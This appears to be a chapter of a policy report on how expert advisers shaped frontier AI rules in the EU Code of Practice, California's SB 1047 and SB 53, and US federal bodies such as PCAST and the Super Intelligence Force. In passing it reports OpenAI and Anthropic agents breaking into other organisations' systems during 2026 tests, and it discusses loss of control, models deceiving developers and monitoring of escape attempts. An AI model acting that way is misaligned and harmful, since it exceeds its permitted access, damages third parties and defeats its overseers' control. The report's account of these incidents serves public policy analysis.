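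Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act rejected the narrow reading. They wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that they called the change dangerous and undemocratic. The final code still names only four risks that every signatory must address: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over whether those count.

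Loss of control is close to the subject that the High-Level Expert Group had reduced to a footnote six years earlier. Models had improved a great deal since then, but the people involved were different too. Bengio, who regards loss of control as a serious danger, was one of the chairs.

Copyright set off even stronger lobbying, according to a non-profit representative quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft replaced a duty to run copyright checks on other companies' datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. The European Parliament's research service explains that the final code contains five copyright measures, including one in which developers undertake to respect website owners' refusals when collecting training data (EPRS, 2025).

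Industry groups agreed with the campaigners on the direction of the changes. Twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*). Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found the final code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the law, though it complained about vague testing duties. BSA, a software lobby that represents Microsoft, praised the code's added flexibility (Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

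### Who got to talk to the chairs?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained about access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half the invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded plenary sessions. There they could submit questions in advance through an online platform, vote for one another's questions and react to speakers with emojis, but they could not unmute themselves. Sources told the two groups that the minutes of the developers' workshops never reached the other participants, despite a promise to share them.

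Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes the reply of Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had been equally able to contribute, using "the same channels". The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced dedicated workshops for model developers, which is hard to reconcile with his statement. The same page also promised extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Van der Geest said that civil society got only one, near the end, where participants learned that only minor changes were still possible.

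There was a case for separate meetings, because developers know how their models work and the drafters needed to find out which measures were practical. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain considered the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's failure to publish the minutes is harder to defend, because a campaigner could have used them to answer a developer's claim that some test was impossible.

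Access became more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), a former Commission director and an AI policy researcher wrote that a few leading US companies received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. At that stage, nobody else could respond to those companies' requests.

The campaigners also worried about the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large model developers. The think tank counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Sources said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Such summaries can determine which objections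 a busy chair notices. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautioned that such ties to companies do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that the two campaign groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

### The power of a missing signature

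By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had committed to signing the code. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Because signing the code was voluntary, developers could threaten to refuse. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reports instead that Meta's top lobbyist demanded significant changes before it would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had come to judge the code's success by whether large companies signed, which encouraged the companies to bargain. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without those companies, so the drafters would concede enough to get them to sign.

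The Commission could make the code generally valid throughout the EU by a legal act, even if no company signed, and it could write its own rules if the code proved inadequate. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to remember these powers and resist the pressure. But in early 2025 the US government was also criticising the code, and a dispute with American companies could have become a trade dispute.

### From the code to the developer

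The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), turns the Act's general duties into commitments. A company that signs writes a Safety and Security Framework, its overall plan for managing systemic risk. It then applies the plan to each new model and records the results in a report for the AI Office. A sentence the drafters wrote about outside evaluators can then become a task for a specific team before a model's release.

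Meta didn't sign the code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. It can't rely on the code to show compliance, so it has to convince the Office that its own methods work equally well. Nemitz and Oueslati expected this to take far more effort than signing. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs called the code a voluntary tool for complying with obligations under the Act. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either, as the second draft stated.

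The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, and developers are still learning what some of the commitments require. On 28 October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8. Under this commitment, a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is being done properly. The analysis includes a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarification. The drafters had left details open in 2025, and experts were filling them in after enforcement had begun.

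OpenAI and Anthropic had both committed to the code a year before they disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The code did not prevent those incidents, but it may help officials deal with them by letting them compare what each company did with its written plan. Most outsiders can't make that comparison, because the full reports go to the AI Office and not to the public.

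## How did an expert report lead to a frontier AI law in California?

In Europe, legislators passed the AI Act first and then asked experts to fill in the details. In California, the legislature passed a bill on frontier AI in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and convened a group of scholars. A year later, he signed a narrower bill that cites their report.

### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before they began training and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.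 The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill this way when it considered the successor bill.

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. In August, Wiener amended it substantially in response to industry advice, as Bustamante reported in a European legal bulletin. He dropped a penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9.

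Yoshua Bengio and another prominent AI researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety also backed it, as did Economic Security California Action, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill. Much of the technology industry opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked the governor for his veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

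Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to deciding which models to regulate by how much money and computation went into them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

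The point about small models is an odd reason for a veto, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still cover others. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he was open to the state acting alone. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and on the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted experts to help.

### Three institutions and 60 comments

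Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing. They recruited colleagues, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all with posts at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie.

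None of the 23 is listed as a company employee, but the report gives only their institutions. It contains no declarations of financial interests like those the EU publishes, so readers couldn't tell if a professor owned part of an AI start-up. The report does disclose one intellectual tie. Its chapter on incident reporting builds on advice from a federal committee, and a footnote states that some of the writers had also written that advice.

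The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments through an online form. Twenty-four named reviewers had also read it, including Bengio and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. The group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society, and summarised them without naming the respondents. Some respondents published their own submissions, such as the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, but otherwise outsiders can't tell which company asked for what. The chairs of the EU's code, by contrast, had explained which kinds of participants wanted each change.

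Commenters disagreed about whether computing power was a useful threshold, though all accepted that it had serious flaws. Others doubted that there were enough qualified outside evaluators. In the final report of 17 June, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone and added a discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees. It also included new evidence that models could help novices make weapons, much of it from the companies' own safety reports.

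### Lessons from tobacco and oil

The report does not support or oppose any bill. Its theme is "trust but verify," meaning that officials should use what developers know about their models, but someone independent should be able to check that information.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group interpreted that phrase broadly. It included simulations, tests and the history of other industries, which officials can use before an AI disaster happens, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

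The group's main historical example is tobacco. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the manufacturers' own studies confirmed that it was harmful. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more research. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which companies had lobbied for over a stronger warning. The companies' evidence became public through lawsuits, which the four largest manufacturers settled in 1998. They had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

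Oil companies also knew more than they told the public. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and said carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders need to assess the risks too, because a company that discloses its findings can still present them misleadingly.

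Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, since AI companies publish safety reports and pay people to look for flaws in their models. The group had already written that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. I think the comparison is limited by hindsight instead. Historians know how the tobacco and oil cases ended, so we can't use those cases to judge how dangerous AI is.

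 They do show why a company that profits from a product should not be the only one to judge the evidence about it.

### What the group recommended

The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and how people use their models. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release.

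Developers can only disclose what they know, so the group also wanted outsiders to test models. Thousands of people are willing to, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who find flaws may lose their accounts. The group endorsed a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested.

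Whistleblowers need protection for a similar reason. Most existing laws protect people who report illegal acts, but it may be legal for a company to release a model in breach of its own safety policy. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report such breaches, perhaps including contractors as well as employees.

The group proposed a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, similar to those for aircraft incidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report, and users could choose to. The list of reportable events would start short so that minor complaints did not overwhelm officials.

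The group's advice on thresholds partly supported Newsom's veto. Computing power is easy to estimate before training but is a poor predictor of how people will use a model, so the group recommended using it only as a first filter. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. It advised lawmakers to make sure they could replace whatever measure they chose.

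### What SB 53 requires

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, in the legislature. According to FastDemocracy, the Senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025. At that point the bill mainly dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the final report, Wiener expanded it to cover safety protocols and incident reports. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

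The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

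A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

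The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

The group offered principles rather than draft clauses, so comparing its report with the law takes some judgement.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does | Result |
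|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and risk assessments | Large developers publish a framework, and summaries of their assessments with each new model | Adopted |
| Publish how developers obtain data and how people use the models | No such duty, though a separate California law covers training data | Absent |
| Have independent outsiders assess risks | Large developers describe how far they used outsiders, but need not use any | Weakened |
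| Give good-faith researchers a safe harbour | No provision | Absent |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors, even if nobody broke a law | Protects reports of serious danger, but only by employees who work on critical safety risks | Weakened |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Does both, with a short list of incidents | Adopted |
| Use computing power only as a first filter, and avoid thresholds based on company size | Uses computing power to decide who is covered, then revenue to decide who has the heavier duties | Weakened |
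| Make thresholds easy to update or replace | A state department recommends changes every year, but the legislature must pass them | Weakened |

### Why the audits fell out

On 16 July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee voted 9 to 0 to add compulsory audits to SB 53, despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). An outside auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee said this would carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment. The requirement would not have started until 2030 because few firms could do such audits yet.

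By September, lawmakers had cut the audits from the bill, so delaying them by four years had evidently not been enough to save them. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the audits first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported it. It is not clear from the analysis who asked for which cut.

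Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the July wording, a loss of control counted if it caused financial damage, but under the final law it must cause death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody was hurt. An incident like that would probably have counted under the July wording, but under the final law it might count only through a separate clause on models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

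The loss of the audits also shows in the law's preamble. The working group had named three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The legislature copied the group's sentence almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations.

### Audits return in 2026

A year later, Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. These organisations must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for independence and transparency. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chaired the committee that had added audits to SB 53.

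Technology trade associations also opposed SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it and an organisation called Fathom sponsored it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer with weak safeguards can decline it. The two laws are more useful as preparation for compulsory audits, because companies will find it harder to argue that such audits are impractical if California acquires a profession of qualified auditors.

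Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits. Legislators there were already considering the idea when the California group wrote its report.

SB 813 "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The bill matches the recommendation, but McNerney didn't get the idea from the panel's report. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* dates the bill to 21 February 2025, almost four weeks before the panel published the first draft of its report.

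### Did the report cause the law?

There is stronger evidence that SB 53 came from the report. The legislature cites the working group twice in the preamble and borrows several of its principles, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations. The timing also fits, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's July amendments.

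But safety protocols were already central to Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which also proposed the public computing cluster. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for both bills. Wiener also had a tactical reason to cite respected experts, whether or not they changed his mind, because the governor had rejected SB 1047 for lacking a scientific basis.

The politics had also changed. When the report appeared, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. On signing SB 53, Newsom stressed California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The bill also required less of companies, and Newsom might have signed one this mild without any report. It created no new regulator and no power to block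 a release, and the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

The report probably influenced what kind of law California passed more than whether it passed one. It gave Wiener a reason to build the new bill around disclosure and incident reports, and it made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, since he had chosen the experts himself. It had the least influence on the law's thresholds. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it singled out models by cost and computing power. His experts then advised against relying on computing power or company size, but the law he signed uses both.

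## What have advisers to the US federal government achieved?

California's governor asked scholars for advice on frontier AI, whereas Congress and successive presidents have given many more advisory seats to people who run technology companies or invest in them. Congress has followed some of their advice on research, chips and defence, but has not used any of it to impose safety duties on the developers of frontier models.

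### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its annual defence policy act of August 2018, and asked it how the United States should develop AI to meet its security and defence needs. Senior members of both parties on six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair.

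The commissioners included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. Others came from universities, a NASA laboratory and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies.

The commission published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. It warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and it took seriously China's ambition to lead the field within a decade. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Writing almost two years before ChatGPT was released, they were much more concerned about falling behind China than about companies losing control of their own models.

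The commission had a better record in Congress than most advisory bodies, though lawmakers were readier to follow some kinds of advice than others.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Subsidise advanced chip factories in the United States | Congress authorised grants in January 2021 and funded them in 2022, in a package of about $52.7 billion for the chip industry |
| Give researchers computing power and data through a national AI research resource | Congress set up a task force to plan it in January 2021, and a pilot opened in January 2024 |
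| Double non-defence spending on AI research each year, to reach $32 billion in 2026 | Spending stayed far below this, though a bipartisan group of senators repeated the target in 2024 |
| Found a digital academy to train technologists for the government | Not founded |
| Create a council under the vice-president to coordinate technology strategy | Not created |

The commission made it easy for Congress to act. It sent recommendations every few months instead of waiting for its final report, and it supplied draft legal text for many of them. Some of the lawmakers who had chosen the commissioners also wrote the annual defence policy act, so a recommendation could become law without a bill of its own.

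The commission can't claim all the credit for the chip subsidies. Chipmakers lobbied for them, and a chip shortage during the pandemic had shut down car factories.

### Closed meetings and private investments

The commission at first worked in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that a body covered by that law could not also be an advisory committee with a duty to meet in public. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, and the commission opened its meetings.

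By then the commissioners had been meeting for more than a year and had published an interim report. The public could watch them finish the recommendations but had missed the meetings where they chose what to work on.

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. The public could not see a list of these investments. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules, but the conflict-of-interest statute probably does not cover general advice to spend more on AI.

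Similar questions arose about the commissioners' employers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Each had had an employee on the commission. That doesn't show that the commission helped them win, since they were the largest American cloud providers and the Pentagon had been planning to buy cloud services for years. But a commission with fewer employees of Pentagon suppliers would have been better placed to warn the Pentagon against buying too much.

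### Two bodies from the Biden years

The January 2021 law that set up the research task force also created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president on subjects such as competitiveness, research, jobs and accountability. Its first members, appointed in 2022, came from companies, universities and civil society, and its vice-chair was a Google executive.

In a draft report dated two days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, NAIAC (2025) pointed out that its mandate was consistent with four priorities of his first term: research, industry, the workforce and American values. This was sensible, because a president is more likely to read advice that starts from his own aims. But it may also make it harder for the committee to tell him that those aims are wrong.

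The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had much more famous members. The department announced 22 of them in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, a state governor and Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the California report, were also members. The board was set up to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

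In November 2024 the department published a framework that it had developed with the board. The framework proposed voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. For example, it recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that operators keep people involved in decisions that could cause harm.

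The board lasted nine months. On Trump's first day back in office, he revoked the executive order behind it, and the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources. This left no board to promote the voluntary framework. NAIAC was better protected because Congress had created it by law.

### A council of chief executives

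In March 2026, Trump appointed the first 13 members of his rebuilt PCAST, the president's science and technology council. Twelve of them are business executives or investors.

President Biden's council worked on AI differently. Two of its three co-chairs were professors, Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology and Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the council met on a public livestream on 23 April 2024 to consider a report on how AI could speed up scientific research. According to Taylor, when Biden announced his members in 2021, he stressed the range of their expertise, from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science. The new council's expertise is much more concentrated in computing, energy and investment.

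The administration's case for its choice of members starts from the council's purpose. The order that re-established PCAST calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). If that is the aim, it makes sense to ask people who build the technology. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su know what limits the supply of chips. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, so they know what it takes to get a new kind of power station approved. Academics could study these problems, but they would have to get much of their information from the same companies.

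The case is weaker for the other subject the White House wants PCAST to look at, the opportunities and challenges that new technologies present to American workers. None of the 13 members is a labour economist or represents a trade union, and several run companies that would save money if AI replaced some of their staff. They may well have good ideas about retraining, but they have less reason to ask whether a company should slow down.

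The selection also leaves out parts of the industry. Goldman notes that the list did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk or anyone from Microsoft. No one from Anthropic is on it either. Meta and Google therefore have a voice on the council that their competitors lack. The president could correct this when he fills the remaining seats.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI, not just machines cleverer than people, and in September he ordered federal agencies to use it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

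Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. According to Hindustan Times, his three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice also take part from outside the government.

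This makes the force closer to a cabinet committee than to PCAST. It gives its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, but several members run agencies that can act on them without waiting for Congress. The public may see little of its discussions because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that this exemption still applies when outsiders take part without a vote.

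*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report to the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also describes a warning to AI companies that the force would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they began with the first meeting on 15 October.

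The report has to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force will also look at threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. Four months is a short time for this much work, especially for people who also run government departments full-time.

At its first meeting, the task force chose three areas of risk to address: cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". NDTV reported that it would also develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A new committee would coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. According to the White House, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

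They may still propose one. The charter suggests examining whether the law should require companies to report security incidents, according to Hindustan Times. Two days after the meeting, Clayton gave an example of why the force was considering this. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk (2026) cites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI that hacks websites. He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

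A reporting duty would be the task force's most useful recommendation, because the government can't investigate incidents it doesn't know about. California's SB 53 already has one, but it leaves out many incidents in which nobody gets hurt, which a federal rule could cover. But Trump has repeatedly opposed new regulation, and The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the industry to police itself. The task force's charter also covers the harm that too much regulation could do, so opponents of a reporting duty will have a place in the report to object.

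Democrats in Congress were sceptical from the start. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public relations exercise. Trahan's point applies even if the report turns out well, because the next president could abolish the force as easily as Trump's officials abolished the homeland security board.

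The Justice Department has meanwhile set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecuting crimes involving AI. It can also advise on legislation, but under its founding memo this is meant to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memo is dated 13 October, two days before the task force first met.

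### Who is writing the report on AI risk?

The force decided at its first meeting to commission a report from PCAST on the three areas of risk and other concerns. That report is separate from the force's own, but Clayton's group would need PCAST's findings by early February to make much use of them.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a draft or of which council members were writing it. The White House had not announced any special conflict-of-interest rules for the project, leaving only the ordinary ethics rules for government advisers.

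The conflicts of interest here are larger than usual. Six companies signed the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that the force wants to put into practice. Three of them have a founder or chief executive on the council: Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Marc Andreessen, another member, has an investment firm that owns stakes in two more, OpenAI and xAI. If these members help write the chapter on model control and accountability, they will be advising the government on how far to hold accountable companies in which they have a financial interest.

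Trump named Sacks co-chair of PCAST in March, and Sacks also takes part in the force that asked PCAST for the report. He gave up his post as the White House's AI adviser earlier in the year. Other members have ties to each other too. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen's firm before he joined the government. None of this means that the report will be dishonest, but the people who receive it are unlikely to see the industry very differently from the people who write it.

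The council also lacks some of the expertise it needs. The executives know a great deal about cybersecurity, since their companies have to defend themselves every day, and at least two of them run or helped to found companies that build frontier models. But none of the 13 is best known for work on biosecurity. To judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the council will need outside people who have worked with viruses.

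PCAST could deal with much of this without new appointments. It could name the drafters, keep people with a stake in frontier models from drafting the chapter on control, and list the outside experts who helped. If it does as Biden's council did, it will discuss the report at a public meeting before adopting it. Outsiders would then at least learn which members worked on it and hear them answer questions.

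### The White House Accord

Trump and the companies signed the Accord on 29 September, after a meeting at the White House. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not enter other systems in unintended ways.
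- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator does its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) also stresses that companies take part voluntarily. They choose and pay their own auditors. The government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

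The arrangement resembles the auditing of large companies' accounts, which Clayton knows as a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and this works tolerably well. But financial auditors must follow published standards, a public body inspects their work, and investors can read their opinion. The Accord has none of these safeguards so far. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its models' escape attempts, under the four layers, the company's board would find out but nobody outside the company would.

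In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested that part of this gap might be closed by having auditors report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. He did not want the government to rely on the companies' word that they had done the work. To check for itself, the government would need a law or contract to enforce and people who can judge an audit of a frontier model.

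The Accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, outside audits. Lawmakers removed compulsory audits from the California bill after companies objected, and a year later the largest developers promised the president that they would hire outside auditors. The promise binds them less than a legal duty would, because they can drop an auditor they dislike without paying a fine.

Officials from the force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

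Companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check, which is a little odd. An auditor that starts early could help to improve the standards, but might also end up checking its own work. The dates are still useful because they fall just before the force's report is due, so Clayton can tell the president which companies kept their promises.

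### The government's own testers

The force and PCAST both need evidence about models that does not come from the companies. A small unit in the Commerce Department produces such evidence, and in 2026 the White House took much closer control of the unit.

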